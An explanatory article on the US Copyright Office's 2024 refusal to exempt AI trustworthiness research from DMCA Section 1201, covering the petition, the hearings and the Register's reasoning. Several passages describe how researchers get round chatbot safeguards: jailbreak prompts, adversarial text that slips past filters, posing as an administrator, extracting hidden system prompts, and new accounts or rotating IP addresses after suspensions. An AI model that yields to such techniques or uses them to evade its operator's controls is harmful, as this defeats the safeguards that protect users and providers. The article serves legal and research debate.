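# The 2024 refusal of a DMCA Section 1201 exemption for AI trustworthiness research

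## What does Section 1201 forbid, and how is an exemption granted?

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, refused to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems from a US law against breaking digital locks. She acted on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the US Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights. The request, which the Office labeled Class 4, concerned people who test generative AI for bias, discrimination and other harmful or unintended outputs.

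Congress enacted Section 1201 of title 17 of the United States Code in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which implemented two international copyright treaties in US law. Because anyone can copy a digital file quickly and almost perfectly, Congress wanted to give legal backing to the technical barriers that copyright owners were putting around their works.

### The ban and its penalties

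Section 1201, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces in full, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Such a measure is called an access control or, by many lawyers, a "technological protection measure" (TPM). Circumventing one means descrambling a scrambled work, decrypting an encrypted one, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a user has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt qualifies because the user has to supply information, the password. Since "effectively" refers to how a measure works, even a weak measure can qualify.

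Circumvention means getting past the lock on a work, whatever the person does next. It is separate from copyright infringement, which means doing something with a work that the law reserves to its owner, such as copying or distributing it. For example, a lecturer who decrypts a film disc to show a short clip in class may still have broken Section 1201, even though the clip may well be fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Congress kept fair use as a defense to infringement but wrote no matching defense to circumvention.

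Congress also banned trafficking, which means making, importing, selling or otherwise providing tools designed mainly for circumvention. This ban covers tools that defeat either access controls or copy controls (measures that prevent copying), while the ban on circumvention itself covers only access controls.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue in federal court under Section 1203. A judge can issue an injunction, impound equipment and award attorney's fees. The injured party can claim either its actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If an automated script sent 1,000 prompts to a chatbot and a court counted each as an act of circumvention, statutory damages would range from $200,000 to $2.5 million, although participants in Class 4 disputed whether a prompt can circumvent anything at all. Courts may triple the award against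 a person who offends again within three years of a judgment. They may also reduce it for a violator who had no reason to know that the act was unlawful, and must waive damages altogether if that violator is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution, or a public broadcaster.

Section 1204 imposes criminal penalties only on violators who acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offenses. The section does not apply to nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions or public broadcasters, so a nonprofit university that tests an AI system risks only civil suits, while a commercial testing firm could also be prosecuted.

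Congress wrote permanent exceptions into the statute for nonprofit libraries and schools deciding whether to acquire a work, government investigations, reverse engineering to make programs work together, encryption research, the protection of minors and of personal information, and security testing. The security testing exception looks closest to AI research but is of little use to outsiders. It applies only to tests for "a security flaw or vulnerability", requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, and does not cover a tester who breaks another law in the process.

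### The triennial rulemaking

Every other lawful use can be exempted only through new legislation or a proceeding that the Copyright Office runs every three years. The House Commerce Committee feared in 1998 that a flat ban would undermine fair use and described the proceeding as a "fail-safe" mechanism. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the first proceeding, in 2000, produced two exemptions, while in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

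The U.S. Copyright Office most recently described the procedure in June 2026, in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), which opened the tenth proceeding. The dates below are from the ninth proceeding, which dealt with Class 4. They come from the Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) and the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

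1. Petition. The Office issued a notice of inquiry on June 8, 2023, and accepted petitions for new exemptions until August 25. A petition only has to describe the proposal; the evidence comes later. A request to widen an existing exemption counts as a request for a new one. The Office received eleven petitions for new or expanded exemptions.

2. Notice of proposed rulemaking. On October 19, 2023, the Office named the existing exemptions that the Register meant to renew and sorted the new proposals into seven classes for comment.

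3. Three rounds of written comments. Supporters filed their legal arguments and evidence by December 22, 2023, opponents answered by February 20, 2024, and supporters replied by March 19. The 2026 notice bars new issues and new evidence from the reply round onward, which makes a thin opening case hard to repair.

4. Hearings. Over three days in April 2024, 41 people representing 19 groups spoke by video link. The Office then put written questions to participants on two of the classes and held three further meetings, whose summaries it published.

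5. Consultation with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. The Register must consult its head and "report and comment" on the agency's views, but she need not follow them. NTIA sent its letter on September 24, 2024.

6. The Register's recommendation. Perlmutter delivered hers on October 18, 2024, with draft text for the exemptions she supported.

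7. The Librarian's rule. Hayden signed it the same day and accepted the recommendation for every class. It took effect on October 28.

Existing exemptions have had a shorter renewal process since the 2018 proceeding. A petitioner declares that the exemption is still needed and that nothing material has changed, and the Register recommends renewal unless an opponent produces evidence that the old record is no longer reliable.

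Nearly seventeen months passed between the first notice and the final rule, and a petitioner who fails must wait for the next cycle. In its consultation letter, NTIA (2024) complained that granting exemptions only every three years makes it hard to respond to "fast-paced technological developments", and concluded that the process may no longer adequately balance the interests of rights holders and lawful users. The Librarian has conceded part of this, and a later NTIA commentary quotes her view that Section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

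### What a petitioner must prove

An exemption requires a class of copyrighted works, a use of those works that is likely to be noninfringing, and an adverse effect on that use that the ban itself causes, now or within the next three years. The record as a whole must show that each condition is more likely than not to hold, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. In practice, supporters of an exemption have to supply the evidence, since they know best what the ban has stopped them from doing.

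The class must be narrower than copyright law's broad categories but cannot be arbitrary. Computer programs and scientific journals are both legally "literary works", yet Congress thought them too different to share an exemption. It also thought a class limited to Westerns would be too narrow. The Register can narrow a proposed class by type of user or use, and sometimes she can recommend an exemption only with a careful limit of this kind.

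The second condition requires that the use be *likely* to be lawful, so an argument that it might be fair use is not enough. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that no "rule of doubt" favors the petitioner. The Office does not require a precedent directly on point, but it will not use the rulemaking to break new ground on fair use.

Class 4 failed mainly on the causation requirement, because the Register traced the researchers' difficulties to AI companies' control over their own platforms. The requirement goes back to the committee reports of 1998, in which Congress excluded harms caused by market trends, other technological developments or the changing roles of libraries and distributors. For example, if a scholar cannot study a program because its maker has stopped selling it, permission to circumvent would not make the program available.

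The adverse effect must also be substantial. Congress asked for "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts" and ruled out "mere inconveniences" and isolated cases. A petitioner who relies on future harm alone must show extraordinary circumstances, with evidence that is "highly specific, strong and persuasive". This standard is hard to meet in a field where the main complaint is that fear of liability deters people from starting work, because projects that never started leave few records.

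In judging adverse effects, the Register and the Librarian must examine five statutory factors:

1. how far copyrighted works are available for use;
2. how far works are available for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education;
3. the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
4. the effect of circumvention on the market for, or value of, copyrighted works;
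5. any other factor that the Librarian considers appropriate.

The third factor mentions research but does not automatically favor researchers. The Register weighs the harm the ban does against the harm an exemption would do, and the petitioner must also satisfy the other conditions, so an activity's social value cannot win an exemption by itself. When the Office announced the 2024 rule, its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the refusal of Class 4 was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

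### What an exemption does and does not protect

An exemption lasts three years and lifts only the ban on circumventing access controls. Under Section 1201(a)(1)(E), it is no defense to any other claim under title 17, including copyright infringement. The Librarian also cannot release anyone from a contract or another statute. A researcher with an exemption could therefore still breach a website's terms of service or face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

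The Librarian also cannot lift the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools, so a person may be allowed to break a digital lock but have no lawful way to get the tools from someone else. NTIA regards this as a serious defect because most people who qualify for an exemption lack the skill to use it without help. It warned that exemptions could become "a de facto nullity". Skilled researchers can write their own circumvention code, but the ban may still limit their ability to share it with others who want to repeat their tests.

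### The security research exemption

The supporters of Class 4 modeled their request on an existing temporary exemption for security research, which the Librarian renewed in 2024 without opposition. That exemption, printed in the Federal Register as 37 CFR 201.40(b)(18), allows a person to circumvent access controls on computer programs "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". The researcher must work either on a lawfully acquired device on which the program runs, or on a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has authorized the work.

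To qualify as good-faith security research, the work must involve accessing the program solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". It must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices that run the program, or of the people who use those devices, and must not use or keep the findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. The exemption is not a safe harbor from other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

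A researcher might buy a home voice assistant, decrypt its software in a laboratory and find that a stranger on the same network can switch on the microphone. This work meets every part of the definition because the researcher acquired the device lawfully, the defect is clearly a security flaw, and reporting it to the manufacturer promotes users' safety.

Now suppose the researcher gets past an access control on a program that screens loan applications to submit pairs of applications that are identical except for names associated with different racial groups. The program recommends refusal more often for one group. This is a serious defect, but no intruder has broken in and no data has leaked, so it is doubtful that it counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability" in the ordinary sense. The definition mentions "safety" only in its condition on how researchers use their findings, and they must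 still be testing for a security flaw. In August 2024 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a partnership of the Hacking Policy Council, a security industry group, and academics who study AI, wrote to the Office that trustworthiness research lacked legal protection "on par with security research".

NTIA suggested that biased, discriminatory or infringing output could count as a security flaw, so the existing security exemption might cover some trustworthiness research. It asked the Register to interpret the exemption that way if she would not grant a new one. She declined, writing in the U.S. Copyright Office recommendation that nobody had petitioned to expand the security exemption. She also doubted that the record would have supported an expansion, since security and trustworthiness research were "distinct uses".

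Her remaining reason applies even to tests for ordinary security flaws. The best-known AI chatbots are hosted, meaning that they run on the provider's servers and users reach them through an account. An outside tester doesn't own the device the model runs on, and so needs the provider's authorization to qualify for the exemption. A broader reading of "security flaw" would not have removed that requirement.

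## What exemption did the researchers ask for, and who took which side?

### From bias to trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss, founder of the IT security and consulting company Chinnu, Inc., filed the petition in 2023. He asked for permission to circumvent access controls on "copyrighted generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases". (Generative models produce text, images or other content.) LexBlog quotes him as calling fair AI decisions "a societal imperative". According to the U.S. Copyright Office recommendation, he wanted the exemption to include measures against misuse but proposed no regulatory text. He filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing, so others had to argue for the exemption.

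Three organizations did so in December 2023: the Hacking Policy Council (HPC); HackerOne, a company that works with outside researchers to test its customers' systems; and OpenPolicy, a technology policy company. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined them in March 2024 as the Joint Academic Researchers. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, spoke in support of the group's comments on April 17, 2024, at a two-hour session transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). He and Kevin Klyman represented the group at a meeting with the Office in August.

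The supporters first widened the range of works from generative models, which Weiss had named, to "computer programs" on any device that runs an AI system. OpenPolicy wanted the exemption to reach "broader categories of AI systems". Longpre called the line between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial", because facial recognition is not generative but still needs testing for bias.

They also widened the exemption's purpose. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) asked for protection for tests of "bias, discrimination, and other harmful or undesirable outputs". Weiss agreed, and added copyright infringement, synthetic content and sexual imagery. HPC at first called this "alignment" research, meaning work on keeping AI consistent with social norms. In March it switched to "trustworthiness", which NIST and ISO, the US and international standards bodies, had already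 defined.

Weiss had set no condition on where testing took place. The supporters narrowed the request by adding the device condition from the security research exemption.

### The proposed wording

HPC's final text has five clauses and appears in an addendum to the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of the August meeting.

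1. The exemption covers computer programs. The researcher must circumvent "solely for the purpose of good-faith AI trustworthiness research", and must do so either on a lawfully acquired device on which an AI system operates, or on a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has authorized the work.

2. Such research means accessing a program solely to test for or investigate "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system". The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm, use the findings primarily to promote the system's trustworthiness, and not use or keep them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

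3. "Artificial intelligence" has its existing meaning in US law: a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A credit-scoring program fits this definition as well as a chatbot does.

4. An "AI system" is any software, hardware, tool or other system that operates "in whole or in part using AI".

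5. The exemption gives no protection from other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Most of this follows the security research exemption. The main change is the list of harms in clause 2, which replaces "a security flaw or vulnerability".

Infringement was on that list, and a lawyer for the Office asked whether copyright owners would welcome research into how far AI models reproduce copyrighted material. Harley Geiger, HPC's founder, answered that a system is unreliable if it produces infringing material against its maker's intention, and that reliability is part of trustworthiness. Michael Ayers spoke for AACS LA, which licenses the content protection on Blu-ray discs. He doubted that the benefit would outweigh the risk to other works if someone circumvented a Blu-ray player's protection.

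Supporters disagreed about whether to keep the word "solely". OpenPolicy wanted to delete it because a tester might also earn a grant or a bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw). Geiger kept it, and noted that the Office had said in the 2021 rulemaking that publishing a paper, or testing as part of a paid job, did not breach the condition.

Clause 1 fits the research badly. Like the security research exemption, it would not seem to cover a tester who uses a new account to return to a hosted chatbot after the company has suspended the old one. NTIA deleted the device condition from the version it endorsed because most of the research in the record lacked the operator's authorization.

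### The obstacles that researchers described

Geiger said researchers needed access to the user interface, the code that drives the algorithm, and the APIs that other software uses to communicate with an AI system. The supporters described three main obstacles.

Geiger gave the example of a researcher who tests an AI system for discrimination and loses the account when the operator notices. The researcher then breaches the terms of service by opening another, perhaps with a new email address, credit card and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). HPC and the academics cited a real case, in which Gary Marcus and Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney readily produced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned the researcher's account and its replacements, then changed its terms to warn anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to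 come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre added that co-authors of his who tested Midjourney had also lost their accounts and the money they had paid.

*Rate limits* cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. HPC said that researchers get around them by rotating IP addresses, opening another account, or using software that waits longer after each refusal. Its best evidence came from a study by Deng, Liu, Li and colleagues of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. They reported running only "a small experiment due to the rate limit and account suspension risks".

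*Algorithmic safeguards* are measures inside an AI system that block undesired or harmful outputs. Developers filter the user's prompts or the model's answers, or train the model to refuse. Longpre's group said researchers add "adversarial text" to a prompt so that a filter no longer catches it. Geiger described persuading a system that the user is an administrator to whom the restrictions do not apply. As evidence that this is an active field, HPC cited a study by Shen and colleagues, who tried jailbreaks in thirteen areas that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, from hate speech to legal advice.

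The academics also complained that companies made undocumented changes to models during testing and withdrew access to logits, the raw scores a model uses to choose its next word. Permission to bypass a digital lock would hardly solve these problems, because they arise when a company declines to share information or keep a model stable.

The supporters had good evidence that companies block and suspend testers, but less evidence that Section 1201 in particular deterred them. Longpre relied on an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and other professionals described a fear of legal reprisal. Steven Englund, a lawyer for the film, music, news and video game industries, had searched the letter for "circumvention" and "Section 1201" and found neither. Longpre replied that a short community letter would not list statutes. A 2024 paper that he and colleagues submitted did name Section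 1201 as a risk. He also said that researchers in his lab had considered testing OpenAI's systems, emailed the company, received no reply and continued to worry about liability. Their worry began with the terms of service, so the example helped Englund's argument more than Longpre's.

Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers objected that the Office had not demanded lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters before granting related exemptions.

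### Could researchers simply ask permission?

Some companies already invited outside testing through research access programs and "bias bounties", which pay people who find biased outputs. The Office asked why these were not enough. Longpre answered that companies choose whom to admit, and that many leading researchers had applied without success or even a reply. In his view, special permission went to a few elite institutions rather than the wider research community.

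Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described a problem that one company's permission cannot solve. When a customer hires HackerOne to test its product, the testers may find that the fault lies in another company's underlying language model. The model's owner has not agreed to the testing, and Cohen said there was concern about whether to report such findings. Geiger made a similar point about online shops that license a model. The model may behave differently in a shop than on its developer's own site, but the shop may have no bounty program.

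Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy pointed to "sock puppet" audits, in which testers create several user profiles with different characteristics and compare how a system treats them. Terms of service that prohibit invented users can block these audits entirely. She also argued that bias research benefits from testers of varied backgrounds, and that selective programs limit that variety.

Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, disagreed that more bounties would always be better. He said a security tester either breaks into a machine or does not, whereas judgments about bias vary between cultures. He suggested solving the problem within the industry and told Longpre, "you could've emailed me". Longpre thought this wouldn't work for thousands of researchers, because a company might have one or two people answering their emails. Selected researchers can do good work under such arrangements,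 but a tester who needs a company's consent is less free to report findings that embarrass it.

### Support from the government

The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Office on April 15, 2024, two days before the hearing. The letter, as quoted by NTIA, said that independent research into biased, unlawful or otherwise harmful outputs would probably be "essential to ensuring the integrity and safety of AI systems". The Department supported exempting good-faith research on the potentially harmful outputs of AI "and similar algorithmic systems" in the same way as security research that "does not result and is not intended to result in infringement". Its support therefore extended beyond generative AI but assumed that the research would not infringe copyright.

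The Department recommended that the Office consider clarifying the existing exemption for AI security work and also "consider how best to clarify or amend the existing exemptions" to cover bias and other harmful outputs. It did not adopt HPC's text. Karpan (2024), in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, reported this as "some support". HPC and the academics said the letter "unequivocally supports the proposed exemption". This overstated the Department's position, because it backed the aim but left the means to the Office. Englund understated the letter's scope when he called it very much focused on security, and Geiger corrected him by reading out the sentence on harmful outputs.

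Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, co-chair of the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, wrote on May 24 in response to Weiss's petition. He urged the Office to expand the security research exemption to cover flaws in safety as well as security, "where safety includes bias and other harmful outputs", and asked that any exemption contain clear signs of good faith. FedScoop reported that he thought this was the best path to a "robust security ecosystem" for generative AI. No petition had asked to expand that exemption, as the Register later pointed out when she rejected a similar fallback proposal from NTIA.

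NTIA supported the exemption, but its advice, the most detailed given, was less favorable than that support suggests. It concluded that account requirements and rate limits were probably not access controls. It warned that if opening a new account after a suspension counted as circumvention, users of any online service could face liability under Section 1201 for doing so.

NTIA took a different view of some algorithmic safeguards. Many AI systems run on a "system prompt", hidden instructions written by the operator, which may be copyrighted. NTIA reasoned that if a safeguard keeps users from reading those instructions, a researcher who extracts them with a jailbreak has circumvented an access control. This is a better example than any the supporters offered, but it only covers extracting hidden text. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce a racist answer has not obviously gained access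 to any protected work.

NTIA asked the Register to grant the exemption if any of the obstacles fell under Section 1201 and, if none did, to say so plainly. HPC and the academics had asked for the same clarification, which would give them some legal reassurance even without an exemption.

### The opponents and the replies to them

No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. Englund's clients filed as the Joint Creators. AACS LA and DVD CCA, which licenses the scrambling system on DVDs, jointly opposed the exemption only where it might cover AI in products that protect films and other content. Reed's ACT was the third opponent, although he called bias testing "really important" and mainly doubted that a copyright proceeding was the place to deal with it.

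The opponents all thought the request was too broad. Englund said it would cover video games with AI features, streaming services with AI recommendations and even driverless cars. DVD CCA and AACS LA also thought its range of purposes was unlimited. Geiger replied that existing exemptions for computer programs were broader still, since every program can have security flaws but only some use AI. That was a fair comparison of the wording, but David Taylor, for DVD CCA, answered that advocates of security research had returned to the Office repeatedly with concrete examples before they got their exemption. Cohen thought Class 4 could build on that record, but Taylor insisted that each exemption needs its own record.

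The opponents also worried about the films and games that access controls protect. Ayers asked whether a researcher could break the encryption on a Blu-ray player that uses AI to sharpen the picture, to see whether it treats faces of different races differently. Geiger called this "a brilliant example" and said that the exemption should cover it, which confirmed the opponents' reading of the text. He saw no evidence that the exemption would increase piracy, and his wording excluded any use of findings that facilitated infringement. The supporters' clearest case of circumvention therefore came from an opponent's hypothetical, because the player has encryption to break and a chatbot does not.

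Taylor doubted that the chatbot research involved any circumvention. In his experience, circumventing a password meant a brute force attack, in which software tries one password after another, and nobody proposed that. He compared jailbreaks to cheats in a video game, which change how a program performs without giving access to it. Geiger pointed to the statute's broader words, "avoid" and "bypass", and argued that a jailbreak violates Section 1201 if it gets past a safeguard to reach protected information about the system. Englund would not say either way, citing the thin record. NTIA had observed in 2021 that neither side in these proceedings necessarily gains from asking which technical barriers count as access controls. Supporters need a barrier to count as one to win an exemption, and copyright owners may not want a ruling that narrows the definition.

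Englund's most damaging objection was that the Office cannot excuse a breach of contract, so if fear of breaching the terms of service was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter". Geiger answered that the supporters wanted relief only from Section 1201, and that companies would remain free to set terms and suspend accounts. NTIA added that the Register had accepted in 2021 that Section 1201 can cause harm of its own even where other laws restrict the same research, because it can turn a minor violation into a substantial liability. This is a sound answer on liability, but researchers could still lose their accounts.

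Reed raised the possibility that a competitor might use "research" as cover to collect a rival model's answers and train its own model on them. Geiger thought building a commercial product would probably fall outside the word "solely".

Finally, the opponents called the request premature because the Office was still studying AI and copyright, and NIST was working on red teaming, the deliberate probing of AI systems for failures. Elazari replied that the value of testing was already settled, whatever the Office decided about copyright in AI. Longpre said researchers could not wait another three years when hundreds of millions of people, many of them children, were using systems that barely existed three years earlier. He cited recent findings that the models were far more vulnerable in other languages than in English, the language their makers tested most thoroughly.

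## Why did the Register recommend refusal, and is the reasoning sound?

Perlmutter thought AI trustworthiness research was valuable and probably lawful, but she recommended refusal because she found that Section 1201 was not preventing the research. She gave her reasons over more than thirty pages of the U.S. Copyright Office recommendation, and Hayden adopted them in the final rule.

### How she narrowed the request

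The supporters had described their request in different ways, so Perlmutter first narrowed it to what their evidence covered. She considered an exemption that would cover programs that form part of a generative AI system and would allow good-faith trustworthiness research only on hosted systems.

HPC's wording would have covered every program on a device that runs an AI system, including programs unrelated to the AI. Perlmutter found no evidence to support an exemption that broad. She left out non-generative AI because nobody had given an example of Section 1201 hindering research on it. She accepted the wide range of research purposes, from bias to infringement, because researchers used much the same methods whichever harm they were testing for.

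The limit to hosted systems mattered most. The complaints about accounts, suspensions and rate limits all concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. A researcher who downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine faces none of these obstacles. Longpre and colleagues had made this point themselves in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) when explaining why so much independent testing used Meta's open models. Perlmutter also saw no use for the clause on authorized testing, since a tester with the provider's permission needs no exemption. That left only the testing of hosted systems without permission.

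This was a fair reading of the evidence, but it removed the one clear case of circumvention, the encrypted Blu-ray player.

### Copyright and fair use

A hosted AI system contains many programs besides the model, including ones that provide the user interface, add hidden text to prompts, filter prompts and answers, and count each user's requests. Perlmutter thought that copyright probably protected at least a few of them, but she found the record "thin" on which programs a researcher reaches by getting past a rate limit or a safeguard. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a generative model at all, and a user may never reach the model, because other programs carry prompts and answers between the two. She left these questions open because the answers would not have changed the result.

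She then turned to fair use, which depends on four factors.

1. Purpose of the use. The supporters said that they published overall findings about a system's flaws, which do not replace the system. Englund objected that the exemption was not limited to noncommercial users.

2. Nature of the work. HPC said that the research dealt with functional code, not expressive work. Englund replied that DVD players, streaming services and games would bring in creative works too.

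3. Amount used. HPC said that researchers might access large parts of a system but would need to reproduce only small ones. The opponents did not address this factor.

4. Effect on the market. HPC argued that the research would not compete with AI systems and that correcting their flaws would make them more valuable. Englund saw possible harm if circumvention exposed creative works.

Many of the opponents' objections no longer applied once the class covered only hosted generative AI. Perlmutter concluded that all four fair use factors would favor the researchers if they had done any copying that required a defense.

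### Why she found that Section 1201 was not the cause

The exemption's supporters had to show that they could have lawfully accessed the programs they wanted to study if Section 1201 did not ban circumvention. Register Perlmutter found that they had not shown this, because providers control their own systems and because the research probably does not circumvent an access control.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend accounts, change the model or withhold information whether or not Section 1201 applies. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers", and Longpre and colleagues had accepted that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

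This argument is sound on access but doesn't cover liability, so the refusal depends heavily on Perlmutter's other finding. If the research does not involve circumvention, Section 1201 adds no liability for an exemption to remove. She examined each obstacle in turn.

Perlmutter accepted that an account login is a typical access control, so a researcher who hacked into one could violate Section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who log in with valid credentials and then break the terms of service. Most district courts have held that using a valid credential, even without permission, is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), for example, the defendant entered a password that the plaintiff had generated, and the court held that this did not bypass the password check in its "gatekeeping capacity".

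The same reasoning applies to a suspended researcher who opens a new account. The new credentials are valid, so the login system works as its designers intended. Perlmutter added that finding this conduct outside Section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

Perlmutter found that a rate limit is not an access control, because an access control requires the user to apply something, such as a code, and a rate limit requires the user to wait. NTIA had reached the same conclusion, but its reason was that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has gained access. Perlmutter also doubted that researchers circumvented the limits. Software that waits longer after each refusal is designed to comply with them, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write it.

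The Register had less support for her conclusion about rotating IP addresses. She relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a company had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The defendants could still reach its service through other providers, so the court held that the block did not effectively control access.

Perlmutter found that algorithmic safeguards (filters, hidden instructions and safety training) do not require the user to enter a key or code, and that an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. The line between allowed and forbidden prompts is also unclear. When Rebedea and colleagues tested Nvidia's filtering software on 200 requests, it blocked 97–99% of the harmful ones but also 2–5% of the helpful ones.

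Even if a safeguard were an access control, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak circumvented it. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the user defeats the safeguard's purpose without disabling or avoiding the technology. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data. Research had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

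The number of prompts that get through is weak evidence that there is no access control, because a measure that often fails can still be one. Perlmutter's stronger point is that the user needs no key. This is persuasive for a researcher who gets a racist answer from a chatbot, but less so for NTIA's example of extracting an operator's hidden instructions, which may themselves be copyrighted. She answered only that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to be circumvention, and did not explain why NTIA's example failed.

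### The missing evidence and the statutory factors

Perlmutter also looked for a research project that Section 1201 had stopped, and found none. Deng and colleagues blamed rate limits and the risk of suspension for the small size of one experiment, but that experiment involved only Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. They reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen completed his Midjourney project with replacement accounts despite the bans. Perlmutter saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

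Longpre and colleagues had offered three signs that Section 1201 discouraged research: security researchers had once sought an exemption, OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking in a copyright lawsuit, and someone had filed the Class 4 petition. Perlmutter replied that the security researchers did different work and had a different record, that OpenAI's accusation had no clear link to Section 1201, and that the petition could not be evidence for its own claims.

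Perlmutter agreed with the supporters that they did not always need to show lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters. But she thought the lack of any concrete example mattered here, because she doubted that a Section 1201 claim against these researchers could succeed. This is reasonable, since the petitioner carries the burden of proof in this proceeding. However, a court ruling against a common research method would weaken her finding on the evidence, because it would give researchers the "objective basis" for fear that she found missing.

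The Register's conclusions on the statutory factors followed from these findings. The first three factors, on the availability of works and the effect on research, weighed against the exemption because it would not give researchers meaningfully more access. The fourth, on the market for copyrighted works, was neutral. Under the fifth, which covers any other relevant considerations, she worried that an exemption would imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. For example, an ordinary customer who rewords a prompt after a refusal might seem to need permission.

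Perlmutter also had "significant reservations" about NTIA's version, which had no device condition. Earlier exemptions were meant for works and devices that people had lawfully obtained or accessed, but this one would mainly cover companies' servers. Running a large model costs money, and she thought heavy use by researchers might affect providers' ability to offer free or cheap services. She gave no figures for this cost.

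### A worked example

Suppose a researcher opens an account with a hosted image generator and requests hundreds of portraits of doctors, judges and cleaners to see whether it links certain jobs with certain races. The login system is an access control, but a researcher who logs in with a valid password has not circumvented it.

The generator refuses some prompts that mention race, so the researcher rewords them. Under Perlmutter's reasoning, the filter is not an access control, and the new prompts pass through it like any others. When the researcher reaches an hourly limit, a script waits before trying again, which complies with the limit.

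The company then notices the testing and suspends the account for breach of its terms of service. An exemption from Section 1201 would not restore the account. The researcher signs up again with a different email address and credit card. This probably breaches the contract, but the new password is valid, so Perlmutter would again find no circumvention. Her answer would change if the researcher broke into the login system instead.

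Finally, the researcher saves the images and publishes the percentage of people of each race shown in each job. This is probably fair use, if copyright protects the images at all. An exemption would therefore have made no difference at any step if a court agreed with Perlmutter.

### How far can researchers rely on the refusal?

The Hacking Policy Council treated the refusal as a partial win. Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, said that AI red teamers had "cause to celebrate" because the Office had found that three common methods do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around rate limits. A researcher threatened with legal action over one of these methods could cite the Office's view in reply. Geiger and Chopra also acknowledged that the researchers had no exemption, and that breaking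 encryption for purposes other than security research probably remained illegal.

They reported the direction of Perlmutter's findings correctly but stated them more firmly than she had. She described what was "unlikely" on the record before her, and she called that record thin when discussing IP addresses. Her opinion also has less legal force than an exemption. When the Librarian grants an exemption, the statute lifts the ban for the people it covers. After a refusal, a judge may find the reasons persuasive but can still decide that the same conduct is circumvention.

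### What courts have said since

Courts have since considered similar questions in lawsuits over scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, and one ruling supports the Office. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that a court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. The court held that the file was not an access control and that OpenAI had not circumvented anything. This fits Perlmutter's distinction between breaking a rule and breaking a lock. But a robots.txt file is only a request, so the ruling offers little guidance on systems that actually block people.

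Two cases from 2026 concern such a system, SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep bots out of its search results. It sends unfamiliar browsers a small test that a person's browser passes automatically and most bots fail. SerpApi, a company that sells search data, allegedly got past it by making automated queries look human and by sharing one passed test among many browsers.

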